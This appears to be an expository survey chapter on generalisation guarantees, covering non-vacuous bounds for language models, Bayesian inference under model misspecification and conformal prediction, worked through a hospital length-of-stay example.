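A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text before it. Its usual loss is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the token that came next, in bits. Guessing uniformly among the roughly 50,000 tokens of GPT-2, a network that OpenAI released in 2019, gives a loss of 15.62 bits. The model's loss has no upper limit, so researchers mix a little uniform guessing into its predictions to keep Δ finite.

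*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) reports the first bounds below the guessing level. It assumes that whole documents are sampled i.i.d. The researchers trained a version of GPT-2 so that a much shorter list of numbers determined all 124 million of its weights. The bound on its loss was 12.12 bits, and the measured loss was 10.53 bits. With ordinary training, the bound was 70.76 bits and the measured loss was 4.35 bits. The guarantee was therefore informative only for a bad predictor. A loss of 10.53 bits is equivalent to choosing among about 1,500 equally likely tokens, compared with about 20 for a loss of 4.35 bits.

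There are far more tokens than documents, but tokens in the same document depend on one another. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) handles this dependence by comparing the actual loss on each token with its expected value given all the preceding text. Given that text, the differences average zero, so a standard martingale inequality limits their sum without requiring independence. With over a trillion tokens, extreme compression was no longer necessary. Rounding each weight to a few bits (quantisation) was enough to obtain non-vacuous bounds for networks of up to 70 billion weights.

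However, the bounds apply to the loss on next tokens redrawn in the contexts of the training data, and they don't cover new contexts. Lotfi and colleagues argue that the bounded loss is still informative, because an estimate of it had a 97.9 per cent correlation with accuracy on other tasks across several sizes of GPT-2.

*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) tightened this approach by using the observed variation of the loss, and evaluated it on the Pythia networks, whose training data is public. In the paper's illustrative calculation, a network has 20 training tokens per weight and 3 bits per weight after rounding. Converted to bits per token, its training loss is about 2.9 and the gap is at most about 2.6, so the guaranteed loss is 5.5, compared with 15.6 for guessing. Newer methods don't necessarily give tighter bounds. *Sparse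 Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) reports a bound of 14.84 bits for the small GPT-2, whose measured loss was 7.37.

The closest match between bound and measurement comes from a different kind of training, reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) started from Qwen3.5-4B, a finished network with 4 billion weights. The code for the prior treats that network as known, so it uses bits only to describe the changes. The researchers first trained a large set of changes, then trained a second copy of the network to imitate the result with only 3,984 adjustable numbers, each rounded to one of five values.

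In mathematics, the changes took 7,726 bits for 456,285 training problems, or one bit for every 59 problems. By the formula above, this puts the guaranteed accuracy 7.7 points below the measured accuracy. Allowances for the randomness of the generated answers, and for scoring only 4,096 of the problems, widen the gap to about 11 points. Across mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 points below the measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the starting network's accuracy.

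These guarantees assume that training problems and future problems are drawn i.i.d. from the same distribution. They also assume that the starting network is independent of the training problems, because it is part of the prior. Some of the problems come from public collections several years older than Qwen3.5. If Qwen3.5's original training data contained them, the prior was not independent of the training problems, and the theorem does not apply as it stands.

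Such a bound is also a weaker guarantee for a finished network than a simple test, since testing on 4,096 held-out problems would give a margin of error of about 2 points. The bounds are interesting mainly because they might explain why the training error was a good guide to the error on new problems.

### Does simplicity explain the success of deep learning?

Wilson thinks the bounds are informative about large neural networks, and that "understanding deep learning does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did." A learner can use a very flexible class of predictors, rather than a small one, together with a *soft inductive bias*, a preference for some predictors over others that fit equally well. His example is a polynomial of degree 150, fitted with a penalty that doubles with each higher power of x. It captures the pattern in structured data but can also fit pure noise, much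 as the network of Zhang and colleagues could. He argues that neural networks are similarly biased towards functions with short descriptions, and that this bias is often stronger in larger networks. On this view, the countable-hypothesis and PAC-Bayes bounds already cover the cases that seemed mysterious.

Sterkenburg and colleagues find that explanations of this type assume, without proof, that simplicity is good for prediction. The explanations identify a preference built into the training method, such as one for smooth functions or small weights, and call it a preference for simplicity. A theorem connects the low capacity of a class of predictors to a small generalisation gap, but they know of no comparable theorem for individual predictors. They argue that the word "simplicity" is used in place of a proof and makes a substantive assumption about the problem look like an application of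 Occam's razor.

The countable-hypothesis bound shows that, with high probability, an individual predictor with low training error and a short description has low risk. The proof does not use simplicity in any ordinary sense. It works because at most 2ᶜ predictors can have descriptions of C bits, so those with short descriptions form a small class, and because that class is fixed in advance. If we randomly reassigned the descriptions among predictors before training, the theorem would still hold, but the functions that networks learn would almost certainly have long descriptions, and the bounds would be vacuous. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) makes the related point that any prior is a preference for short descriptions in some language.

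In a footnote, Sterkenburg and colleagues accept that these bounds can be non-vacuous, but reply that they are tight only when the predictors that fit the data are compressible under the chosen prior, which is an assumption about the learning problem. This is right about learning in general, but nobody has to assume that a particular trained network is compressible. Researchers can measure its training error and description length, and the theorem then bounds its risk, given the sampling assumption. This does not explain why the description is short, or show whether it will be short on the next problem. Finzi and colleagues concede the first point, writing that their argument "falls short of explaining why the complexity is low."

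Benign interpolation also poses a problem for Wilson's claim. Suppose that 10 per cent of the labels in a problem with ten categories are randomly wrong. A predictor that fits every label must also encode the errors, which takes at least 0.79 bits per case on average under any prior. The description therefore grows in proportion to the data, and the margin stays at 52 points or more regardless of the number of cases. A sharper version of the bound for predictors without training errors still gives 42 per cent, even if the true risk is barely above 10 per cent. The bound correctly loosens as noise increases, but it cannot explain why fitting the noise did so little harm. The margin is even larger for Nagarajan and Kolter's learner. Because Hoeffding's inequality works in both directions, the mirrored archive forces the margin to nearly 100 points under every prior.

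The language-model bounds do not fill this gap, because those networks do not interpolate. A training loss of 2.9 bits per token is far from a perfect fit, and Wilson notes that many language models do not have more weights than data. The bounds also apply to the rounded networks, and *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) objects that they need not hold for the originals. Wilson answers that compressed networks often perform nearly as well as the originals, which makes the objection less serious in practice. But confirming this requires new data, because two networks that make the same predictions on the training data can still differ on other data.

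Sterkenburg and colleagues consider several ways to justify the preference for simplicity. One is to assume that the world is simple, which they find hard to believe as a general claim. Another is to assume that people collect and organise data in ways that leave simple patterns in them. A more modest approach is to look for structure in one domain at a time. Batterman and Woodward, for example, argue that real photographs have statistical regularities that deep networks are well suited to exploit. Evidence from one domain may not carry over to another. Teney and colleagues argue that the bias of standard networks is close to ideal for classifying images but inadequate for learning from tables, the form most hospital records take.

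## What happens to Bayesian predictions when every hypothesis considered is false?

Bayesian forecasts can be badly wrong if the statistical model does not contain the true distribution, and more data may not help. Like Bayesian inference, a PAC-Bayes bound starts from a prior, but a bad prior loosens the bound without making it false.

### Bayes' rule

Let each distribution in the statistical model have a label θ, and write p_θ for that distribution. Bayesians often call it a hypothesis. The *prior* π(θ) is the probability that the hospital gives to θ before seeing its records. The *likelihood* p_θ(data) is the probability, or probability density, of the records under θ. Bayes' rule multiplies the two and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

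π(θ | data) ∝ π(θ) · p_θ(data).

The result is the *posterior*. The *predictive distribution* for a new patient is the average of all the p_θ, weighted by the posterior.

*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) gives a minimal example of what can go wrong, adapted here to the hospital. Suppose the hospital considers only two hypotheses, that 20 per cent of patients stay longer than a week or that 80 per cent do, and gives them equal prior probability. Each long stay multiplies the odds in favour of 80 per cent by four, and each short stay divides them by four. If the true figure is 60 per cent, 100 records will typically contain 60 long stays and 40 short ones. The odds are then 4²⁰, or about a trillion to one, in favour of 80 per cent, and the hospital gives the next patient an 80 per cent chance of a long stay. Further records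 will make it more confident in the 80 per cent hypothesis but will not move the forecast to 60 per cent.

If the true figure is 50 per cent, there is a 37 per cent chance that 100 records will give one hypothesis a posterior probability at least a million times that of the other, even though the two are equally wrong. The biologist Ziheng Yang has conjectured that this effect explains why Bayesian reconstructions of evolutionary trees are often overconfident.

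### What a correct statistical model provides

Suppose the statistical model is correct, so that the records are i.i.d. draws from one of its distributions, p_θ₀. Suppose also that the model has a fixed number of parameters, p_θ changes smoothly with θ, different values of θ give different distributions, and the prior gives some weight to the neighbourhood of θ₀. Under conditions like these, the posterior concentrates on θ₀ as records accumulate, and the predictive distribution approaches the true one.

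By the *Bernstein–von Mises theorem*, the posterior is also approximately normal in large samples. Its centre is the maximum likelihood estimate, the value of θ that makes the records most probable, and its variance equals the variance of that estimate over repeated samples. A 95 per cent *credible interval*, which contains 95 per cent of the posterior probability, is therefore also a 95 per cent *confidence interval*, meaning that intervals computed this way contain θ₀ in about 95 per cent of repeated samples. Two hospitals with different priors will get nearly the same interval.

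In a statistical model with a fixed number of parameters, more data reduce the influence of a bad prior but generally do not reduce the effect of the model being false (Jewson, 2026, *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*).

### The closest false distribution

Where does the posterior go when no member of the statistical model is true? Write P₀ for the true distribution and p₀ for its density. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which the previous section called relative entropy, measures how far a member is from the truth:

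KL(P₀‖P_θ) = E[log p₀(Z) − log p_θ(Z)],

where Z is a record drawn from P₀. Let θ* be the member with the smallest divergence. By Bayes' rule, the logarithm of the posterior odds of any other θ against θ* is

log(π(θ)/π(θ*)) + Σ [log p_θ(zᵢ) − log p_θ*(zᵢ)].

Each term in the sum has expected value KL(P₀‖P_θ*) − KL(P₀‖P_θ), which is negative. With i.i.d. records, the sum therefore tends to minus infinity by the law of large numbers, and the odds of θ against θ* shrink exponentially. In the example with 60 per cent long stays, the divergence is 0.10 for the 80 per cent hypothesis and 0.38 for the 20 per cent hypothesis.

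This argument compares two members at a time. With infinitely many members, a bad one might do well by luck, so the proof needs further conditions. Robert Berk proved a general result in 1966. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) extended the theory to statistical models with infinitely many parameters. It uses one condition to limit how rich the model is and another to ensure that enough prior probability lies near the closest members.

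The closest distribution is sometimes a good one to use. Take a linear formula with normal noise of constant variance σ². Grünwald and van Ommen show that its expected log loss, −log p_θ, is

(expected squared error)/(2σ²) + ½ log(2πσ²).

For any σ², the coefficients that minimise this also minimise the squared error, so the closest member makes the best predictions that the formula allows. Its σ² equals the average squared error of those predictions. In the two-ward hospital of the first section, for example, the single σ matched the average error but was wrong for each kind of ward.

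In other cases the closest distribution is a poor target. Jewson notes that −log p_θ grows without limit as the density approaches zero, so a few extreme records can determine which distribution in the model is closest. If one record in a hundred is 600 days instead of 6, the closest normal distribution has a mean about 6 days too high.

### Intervals of the wrong width

Even when the posterior settles on a useful value, its spread can be wrong. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012) proved in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* that the posterior is still approximately normal in large samples and centred on the maximum likelihood estimate θ̂, but its variance no longer matches the variability of that estimate.

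The reason is easiest to see with one parameter. Let V be the curvature of the expected log-likelihood at θ*, that is, how quickly its slope falls as θ increases. Let M be the variance, from patient to patient, of the slope of log p_θ at θ*. The average slope over the records is zero at θ̂, and it falls by about V per unit of θ, so

θ̂ − θ* ≈ V⁻¹ · (average slope at θ*).

The average slope has variance M/n, which gives θ̂ a variance of

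V⁻¹MV⁻¹/n.

Statisticians call this the *sandwich covariance*, because M lies between two copies of V⁻¹. The formula also holds for several parameters, with V and M as matrices. The posterior variance is V⁻¹/n, which depends only on the curvature. The two variances agree if the statistical model is correct, because M then equals V, but they usually differ if it is false.

For example, suppose a hospital assumes that stays after a certain operation are normally distributed around an unknown mean θ with a standard deviation of exactly 1 day. The stays are normally distributed, but their standard deviation is 2 days, so V is 1 and M is 4. With a flat prior and n records, the posterior for θ is normal with standard deviation 1/√n, and the 95 per cent interval is the sample average plus or minus 1.96/√n. But the sample average has a true standard deviation of 2/√n, so the interval extends only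 0.98 true standard deviations each way and covers θ in 67 per cent of samples. With 100 records, it extends 0.2 days each way when it should extend 0.39. More records shrink both distances by the same factor, so coverage is 67 per cent at every sample size.

Intervals for a new patient also cover only 67 per cent, because the predictive distribution has a standard deviation of √(1 + 1/n), half that of the actual forecast error.

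Kleijn and van der Vaart use this family of examples to show that coverage can be arbitrarily low. If the true standard deviation were 10 days, the intervals would contain the true mean in 16 per cent of samples. If it were half a day, they would almost always contain the true mean but be twice as wide as necessary. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) emphasises that such failures can occur even when the false model identifies the quantity of interest, as it does here, where the estimate converges to the true mean.

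The hospital could fix the problem in this example by estimating the standard deviation, because the larger statistical model would be correct. The two-ward hospital already estimates its standard deviation, but its intervals are still wrong on each ward.

### Giving the data less weight

A popular repair raises the likelihood to a power η, often called the learning rate:

π_η(θ | data) ∝ π(θ) · p_θ(data)^η.

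This is a *power posterior*, which equals the ordinary posterior when η = 1 and the prior when η = 0. In the example with the wrong standard deviation, setting η = 1/4 makes 100 records count as 25. The posterior standard deviation doubles to 2/√n, and the interval contains the true mean 95 per cent of the time.

With several parameters, a single power η usually cannot correct every interval, because the sandwich variance may be larger than the posterior variance for one parameter and smaller for another. *Bernstein - von Mises theorem and misspecified models* (Bochkina, 2022) reviews compromises, such as choosing η to match the total information about all the parameters. Other methods replace the posterior covariance with the sandwich covariance.

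None of this corrects the forecasts for individual patients. With η = 1/4, the predictive standard deviation in the example is √(1 + 4/n). The intervals for a new patient have 73 per cent coverage with 10 records and 68 per cent with 100, and coverage approaches 67 per cent as the number of records grows. The power η changes only the hospital's uncertainty about θ, which contributes almost nothing to a forecast once there are many records. The error is in the assumed variation between patients, which η does not affect.

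McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024) proved this in general in *Predictive performance of power posteriors*. If the posterior concentrates, then for any range of powers that excludes zero and infinity, the predictive distributions all approach the one obtained by plugging in a single estimate of θ, whether or not the statistical model is correct. Cross-validation therefore can't identify a single best power for prediction, because many powers predict equally well. The choice of power can still matter in small samples. If the first five patients all leave within a week, a plug-in forecast gives future long stays a probability of zero, while a forecast from a power posterior still gives them some probability because of the prior.

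McLatchie and colleagues mention a proposal by Wu and Martin to use the power twice, in the posterior and on each p_θ used for prediction. In the hospital example, raising a normal density with standard deviation 1 to the power 1/4 and rescaling it gives a standard deviation of 2. Both kinds of interval then cover 95 per cent. The method works this well here because the assumed distribution has the right shape and is wrong only in scale.

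### When the posterior prefers complicated formulas

The theorems about the closest distribution describe very large samples and hold only under certain conditions. Grünwald and van Ommen constructed a regression problem in which standard Bayesian inference does badly for a long time before it reaches the best distribution. In an infinite version of the problem, it may never reach it.

In one experiment, the 50 inputs were independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The outcome was 0.1 times the sum of the first four inputs, plus normal noise with variance 1/40. The Bayesian method performed excellently. It averaged over 51 linear formulas, the first using no inputs, the second using only the first input, the third using the first two, and so on up to all 50, with a prior that favoured the shorter formulas.

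In the second version, a fair coin decided the type of each case. On heads, all the inputs and the outcome were zero. On tails, the case came from the same equation as before, but with noise variance 1/20. Half of the cases therefore lay exactly on the true line, and the average noise variance was still 1/40. The closest distribution was also unchanged, with four inputs, the true coefficients and variance 1/40. The only false assumption was that the noise variance is the same everywhere.

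As the sample grew, the posterior moved to formulas with more and more inputs, even though those perfect cases should make the problem easier. Up to about 100 cases, the squared error was roughly three times that of the best formula, and the method underestimated its own error. It recovered in much larger samples, but needed more data to do so with 100 available inputs than with 50. The researchers infer that it might never recover with infinitely many inputs. Grünwald and John Langford had already proved that this kind of failure can be permanent in a more artificial classification problem.

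This happens because the Bayesian prediction is an average of several distributions. A formula with many inputs can pass close to the noisy training cases, so its estimated noise variance is small. All such formulas agree near zero, where the easy cases lie, so their average is very narrow there. Elsewhere they disagree, and the average is wider. The average therefore varies in width as the noise does, which no single member of the statistical model can do. It gives the easy cases such a high density that its total log loss is lower than that of the best single member, even though its central predictions for the other cases are poor.

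By the formula given earlier, any single member with a low expected log loss also has a low squared error, but this does not hold for averages of members. Andrew Barron proved that, for reasonable priors, the expected log loss of Bayesian prediction, added up over the sample, exceeds that of the closest member by only a small amount, even when the statistical model is wrong. The experiment does not contradict this result, because the method did well only on log loss. Grünwald and van Ommen accordingly say that standard Bayesian inference is fine for anyone who cares only about log loss.

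This unexpected success is called *hypercompression*, because a lower log loss corresponds to a shorter code for the data. If a member drawn from the prior had produced the data, the average would beat that member by K or more units of log loss with probability at most e⁻ᴷ. After about 90 cases, the experiment had produced a result whose probability under that assumption was below e⁻³⁰, or about one in ten trillion, so this success was strong evidence of misspecification.

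Bochkina attributes the failure to the prior settings and to the large number of inputs relative to records. Part of her calculation sets a parameter of the noise prior to 40, but Grünwald and van Ommen set it to 1/40, so that part does not apply to their experiment. They also tried several other priors, and most did not help. The ratio of inputs to records does matter, since the method recovers in large samples, but the same ratio did no harm when the noise was constant.

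Grünwald and van Ommen propose a repair, *SafeBayes*, that chooses the power η. For each of several values, such as 1, 0.79, 0.63 and so on down to 1/256, the algorithm goes through the records in order. At each step it computes the power posterior from the earlier records, then the expected log loss from predicting the next record with a single θ drawn at random from that posterior. It adds up these losses and selects the η with the smallest total. Because it scores each θ separately and not their averaged prediction, values of θ that predict badly on their own score badly even if their average predicts well.

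With the false assumption, SafeBayes did far better than the standard method. It needed about twice as many records as it did with constant noise, as one would expect when half the records carry almost no information. With the correct statistical model, it was only slightly worse than standard Bayes. Choosing η by Bayesian methods or by cross-validation with log loss failed, but cross-validation with squared error worked well. These results concern samples that are small or in which the ordinary posterior has not yet concentrated, so they are compatible with the theorem that η hardly affects predictions once it has.

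SafeBayes has weaker support from theory than from experiments. Its convergence theorem requires a fixed limit on the ratio between any two densities in the model, which normal distributions with unbounded outcomes violate. The theorem also applies to an average of all the successive posteriors. The paper acknowledges that its example was "evilly chosen". The failure persists on a smaller scale when the easy cases lie near the line instead of exactly on it, but the paper leaves its occurrence in real data to further study.

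### A reading of Bayes' rule that needs no truth

If a hospital knows that all its hypotheses are false, it is unclear what a posterior probability of 90 per cent for one of them could mean. One answer treats the posterior as the solution to an optimisation problem. Among all distributions q over θ, it is the one that minimises

E_q[−log p_θ(data)] + KL(q‖π).

The first term measures how badly the hypotheses favoured by q fit the records, and the second measures how far q departs from the prior. For every q, the expression equals KL(q‖posterior) − log p(data), where p(data) is the average likelihood under the prior. Since log p(data) does not depend on q, and the KL divergence is positive unless q is the posterior, the posterior minimises the expression.

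This *variational* reading goes back to Arnold Zellner, and Bissiri, Holmes and Walker made it the basis of a general theory in 2016. It does not require any of the hypotheses to be true. Jewson explains why the relative entropy and the log loss are natural choices for its two terms. The relative entropy makes updating coherent, meaning that processing the records in two batches gives the same result as processing them together. A score is *proper* if a forecaster can expect to do best by stating the true distribution, and the log loss is the only proper score that depends solely on the density given to the outcome that occurred.

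The theory also allows other losses in place of −log p_θ, and the result is called a *Gibbs posterior*. A hospital worried about mistyped records could use a loss that grows more slowly for extreme errors, and one that wants yes-or-no predictions could count wrong answers. The same trade-off between loss and relative entropy appears in PAC-Bayes bounds, though those come with a guarantee about risk.

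The variational reading explains what someone who accepts this trade-off should compute, but it does not guarantee that the computed probabilities will match frequencies. In the example with the wrong standard deviation, the posterior with 67 per cent coverage minimises the expression exactly. Multiplying a loss by four leaves the best θ unchanged but halves the width of the large-sample intervals. Jewson says that the optimisation provides "no guarantees" that the resulting uncertainty is meaningful, so users must set the scale of the loss by some other criterion, usually coverage in repeated samples.

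### Making the average predict well

The regression experiment showed that an average can predict in ways that no single hypothesis can. McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, make this the purpose of the method. Bayes' rule minimises

−Σ E_q[log p_θ(zᵢ)] + KL(q‖π),

which is the earlier expression written out for independent records. The predictively oriented posterior instead minimises

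−Σ log E_q[p_θ(zᵢ)] + KL(q‖π),

with an adjustable weight on the first term. The only change is the order of the logarithm and the average. The first version rewards hypotheses that fit well individually, and the second rewards a collection whose average fits well. SafeBayes goes the opposite way, since it prevents the average from compensating for bad members.

Stays in the hospital have a standard deviation of 2 days, but every hypothesis assumes 1 day. The ordinary posterior narrows to a single mean as records accumulate. But if the hypotheses are averaged with their means normally distributed with variance 3, the total variance is 1 + 3 = 4, which matches the true variance. The predictively oriented posterior approaches this spread of means and keeps it however many records arrive, so its intervals for a new patient approach 95 per cent coverage. As McLatchie and colleagues describe it,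 the weight on each hypothesis reflects the share of the data that it explains best. The remaining spread therefore no longer represents uncertainty about a single true mean.

In one regression example, the coefficient is 2 for a random half of the cases and −2 for the others. Something similar would happen in a hospital if a treatment lengthened some stays by two days and shortened others by two. The closest single hypothesis under log loss has a coefficient of 0, which is wrong for every case, but averaging the predictions of the hypotheses with coefficients 2 and −2 equally reproduces the true distribution.

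The theorems apply best to cases like these, where some average of the hypotheses equals the truth. If the method uses log loss, coverage then approaches the stated rate as records accumulate. If no average equals the truth, the predictions still approach the best available average and beat the ordinary posterior's whenever averaging helps. However, they are generally not calibrated. For example, if stays had a standard deviation of only half a day, averaging hypotheses that each assume a standard deviation of 1 day could not bring that of the predictions below 1 day, so the "95 per cent" intervals would contain practically every stay.

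The method therefore replaces the assumption that one hypothesis is true with the weaker assumption that some average of the hypotheses is true. The proofs also require the mean score on the records to be close to its expected value for all such averages at once. This is the uniform convergence of the earlier sections, but over a much larger class. If the statistical model is correct, the method loses at most order log(n)/√n in predictive performance compared with the corresponding Gibbs posterior.

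The hospital also faces two practical problems. It can no longer update yesterday's posterior with today's record alone, and it has no explicit formula for the posterior density. McLatchie, Sharrock and colleagues (2026) address the second problem in *Gibbs representations of predictively oriented posteriors* by replacing the distribution over θ with a group of m values, scored by how well their average predicts. The group's joint density has an explicit formula up to a constant, so standard sampling programs can sample from it. The approximation adds a predictive error of order 1/m, which the user can reduce with more computing.

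### Starting from predictions instead of hypotheses

Another approach, *predictive Bayesian inference*, replaces the prior and the likelihood with a user-specified rule for simulating the next record from those so far. A computer uses the rule to add a long series of simulated records to the archive, calculates the quantity of interest from the extended archive, and repeats this many times. The distribution of the answers serves as the posterior. The quantity is usually a feature of the population, such as a median, rather than the outcome of one new patient.

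Frazier and Wang (2026), in *Concentration and Calibration in Predictive Bayesian Inference*, show that predictive Bayesian inference does not avoid misspecification. The posterior concentrates on a value that depends on the simulation rule, and the rule alone determines the stated uncertainty. The intervals' coverage can be 100 per cent or arbitrarily close to zero, even in simple problems. They conclude that the intervals are calibrated only if the rule can capture the process that produced the data.

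Suppose stays follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 5 days, so the true median is 3.5 days. A hospital simulates future stays from a normal distribution with the mean and variance observed so far. Because the median of a normal distribution equals its mean, the hospital's 95 per cent interval for the median will run from about 4.9 to 5.1 days with 10,000 records, and it will almost never contain the true median. A rule that draws each new stay at random from the stays already in the archive would give a sound interval here, but only because the records are i.i.d. Frazier and Wang also propose a way to check the simulation rule against the data, and a later section discusses this kind of test.

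### Sets of distributions

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced *infra-Bayesianism* in 2020 as a theory for agents whose surroundings are too complex for any of their hypotheses to describe in full. In ordinary Bayesian inference, a hypothesis is a single distribution that gives a probability to everything that could happen. Infra-Bayesianism uses a set of distributions instead, so a hypothesis can describe some features of the world and leave the rest open. An agent evaluates each action by its worst expected result over the set, and an extended version of Bayes' rule keeps its decisions consistent as it learns.

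The guarantee then requires only that the true distribution belong to a set, rather than match a fully specified hypothesis. For example, a hospital that knows the mean stay could assume only that stays are normally distributed with a standard deviation of at most 3 days. An interval extending 5.9 days on each side of the mean would cover at least 95 per cent of stays under every distribution in that set. If the actual standard deviation is 2 days, the interval covers 99.7 per cent of stays and is one and a half times as wide as 95 per cent coverage requires. Larger sets are more likely to contain the true distribution but give weaker guarantees. The set of all possible distributions certainly contains it, but no finite interval would cover 95 per cent of stays under all of them.

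## What can conformal prediction guarantee when the predictor is wrong?

Conformal prediction uses the data to set the width of its interval, so it reaches a chosen average coverage for any exchangeable cases. No fixed, finite interval can do this for every distribution. In *Randomness, exchangeability, and conformal prediction*, Vovk (2025) traces the method to discussions with Alex Gammerman and Vladimir Vapnik in the summer of 1996, and recalls that Vapnik took the i.i.d. assumption so seriously that he often left it unstated.

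### The algorithm and its proof

*Split conformal prediction* divides the archive into a training part and a calibration part. To produce intervals with coverage 1 − α, the hospital takes four steps:

1. Train a predictor h on the training part.
2. For each of the n calibration patients, compute the error Sᵢ = |yᵢ − h(xᵢ)|.
3. Sort these errors and let q be the k-th smallest, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.
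4. For a new patient, give the interval from h(x) − q to h(x) + q.

With 999 calibration patients and a target of 90 per cent, k is 900. If the 900th smallest error is 3.2 days and the forecast for a new patient is 5 days, the interval runs from 1.8 to 8.2 days.

To prove the coverage, add the new patient's error to the 999 others. The predictor learned from none of these 1,000 patients, so if the patients are exchangeable, their errors are too. If no two errors are equal, the new patient's error is therefore equally likely to have any rank from 1st to 1,000th. The interval contains the patient's stay exactly when the new error is no larger than the 900th smallest of the other 999, which happens exactly when its rank among all 1,000 is 900 or lower. The probability of this is 900/1,000, or 90 per cent. In general,

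P(Y ∈ C(X)) = k/(n + 1),

which lies between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). For 999 patients these limits are 90 and 90.1 per cent, and coverage is exactly 90 because 0.9 × 1,000 is a whole number.

Ties between errors can raise coverage above the target. Suppose the hospital records and forecasts stays in whole days. If 85 per cent of errors are at most 3 days and 95 per cent are at most 4, the 900th smallest error will almost certainly be 4 days, and the intervals will cover about 95 per cent of patients. A calibration sample can also be too small to give a finite interval. With eight patients and a 90 per cent target, k is 9, but there are only eight errors, so the interval must be infinite.

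The proof works for any predictor, as long as it was chosen without using the calibration patients. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out in an exercise that the guarantee no longer holds if the hospital calibrates two predictors and keeps the one with the lower error on the calibration sample. That choice depends on the calibration patients but not on the new patient, so the calibration patients' errors and the new patient's error are not exchangeable.

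*Full conformal prediction* uses the whole archive for training instead of dividing it. For each candidate stay y, the hospital adds the new patient to the archive with that stay, retrains the predictor on all the data, and keeps y unless the new patient's error is among the largest 10 per cent. This treats the new patient exactly like the others, but it generally requires retraining for every candidate.

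### A bad predictor makes the intervals wide

Suppose a predictor of hospital stays has normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2 days. Its 90 per cent intervals extend about 3.3 days each way. A second predictor adds 10 days to each of the first one's forecasts. Ninety per cent of its errors are below 12.6 days, so a patient whose expected stay is 5 days gets a forecast of 15 days and an interval from 2.4 to 27.6 days. Coverage is 90 per cent for both predictors, but a hospital could hardly plan its beds with the second predictor's intervals.

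The hospital could also keep the signs of the errors and add the 5th and 95th percentiles of these signed errors to each forecast. For the bad predictor, these percentiles are about −13.3 and −6.7 days, which gives an interval from 1.7 to 8.3 days, as narrow as the good predictor's. The bias in the forecast and the shift in the past errors have opposite signs, so they cancel. Xie and Zheng (2020) call this homeostasis in *Homeostasis phenomenon in predictive inference when using a wrong learning model*.

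The cancellation is only partial if the predictor's mistakes vary from patient to patient. When the noise is independent of the inputs, the variance of the errors is the variance of the noise plus the variance of the mistakes, so the intervals must be wider. Xie and Zheng simulated this with an outcome equal to −1 + 2z + 2w plus noise of standard deviation 1. They used 300 training cases and a relative of conformal prediction that leaves out one case at a time instead of splitting the data. Over 200 repetitions, nominal 95 per cent intervals based on both inputs covered 98.5 per cent of new outcomes, with an average width of 4.4. Intervals based on z alone covered 96 per cent with a width of 7.0, and intervals that ignored both inputs covered 98 per cent with a width of 12.1. In these simulations, the new cases came from the same distribution as the training cases. When they did not, the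 intervals that ignored both inputs covered only 33 per cent.

A coverage guarantee is therefore worth little until we know how wide the intervals are. In her blog post *The ML uncertainty revolution is … now?*, Jessica Hullman found the enthusiasm for conformal prediction a little strange, because the usefulness of the intervals still depends heavily on the user's choices. Anastasios Angelopoulos replied in the comments that the method is more of an "insurance policy" on top of other ways of assessing uncertainty than a replacement for them.

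### Coverage for groups and individuals

Average coverage can hide poor coverage for some patients, as it did for the two kinds of ward in the first section. Suppose 80 per cent of admissions are planned and the rest are emergencies. The errors are normally distributed with mean zero and a standard deviation of 1 day for planned admissions and 2.9 days for emergencies. Calibration on the mixed patients gives every interval a half-width of about 2.3 days, which covers 98 per cent of planned admissions and 58 per cent of emergencies. Overall coverage is

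0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 58% = 90%.

The hospital can fix this by calibrating each group separately, a method known as *Mondrian conformal prediction*. The proof then applies within each group, so both have 90 per cent coverage, with half-widths of 1.6 and 4.8 days. But every group needs its own calibration data. If the hospital also divides patients by ward, age and diagnosis, some groups will contain fewer than nine calibration patients, and their 90 per cent intervals will be infinite.

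A similar method gives a guarantee for each group defined by the outcome. For the question about the week, a prediction set can contain "long", "short", both or neither. To decide whether to include "long", the hospital compares the new patient only with long-stay calibration patients, and for "short" it uses only short-stay ones. The sets then contain the right answer for at least 90 per cent of the long-stay patients and at least 90 per cent of the others.

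Ideally, coverage would be 90 per cent for every possible input x:

P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x) ≥ 0.9.

No useful method can guarantee this for all distributions. Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014) proved versions of this result, and Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026) give a short proof in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*. Suppose stays last between 0 and 100 days, and the inputs include a blood measurement so precise that no two patients share a value. Let x₀ be the exact inputs of one new patient. The archive contains nobody with these inputs, so it would look the same if stays at x₀ were spread evenly over the whole range. A method with the guarantee must reach 90 per cent coverage in that case too, so its set at x₀ must contain 90 of the 100 days on average. Because the archive would look the same in either case, the set must be just as large when the stay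 is easy to predict.

The hospital could do equally well without any records by giving the full range nine times out of ten and an empty set otherwise. If stays have no upper limit, the average length of the set at x₀ is infinite. The theorem doesn't apply to inputs that have a positive probability, such as the ward, which is why calibrating each group separately works.

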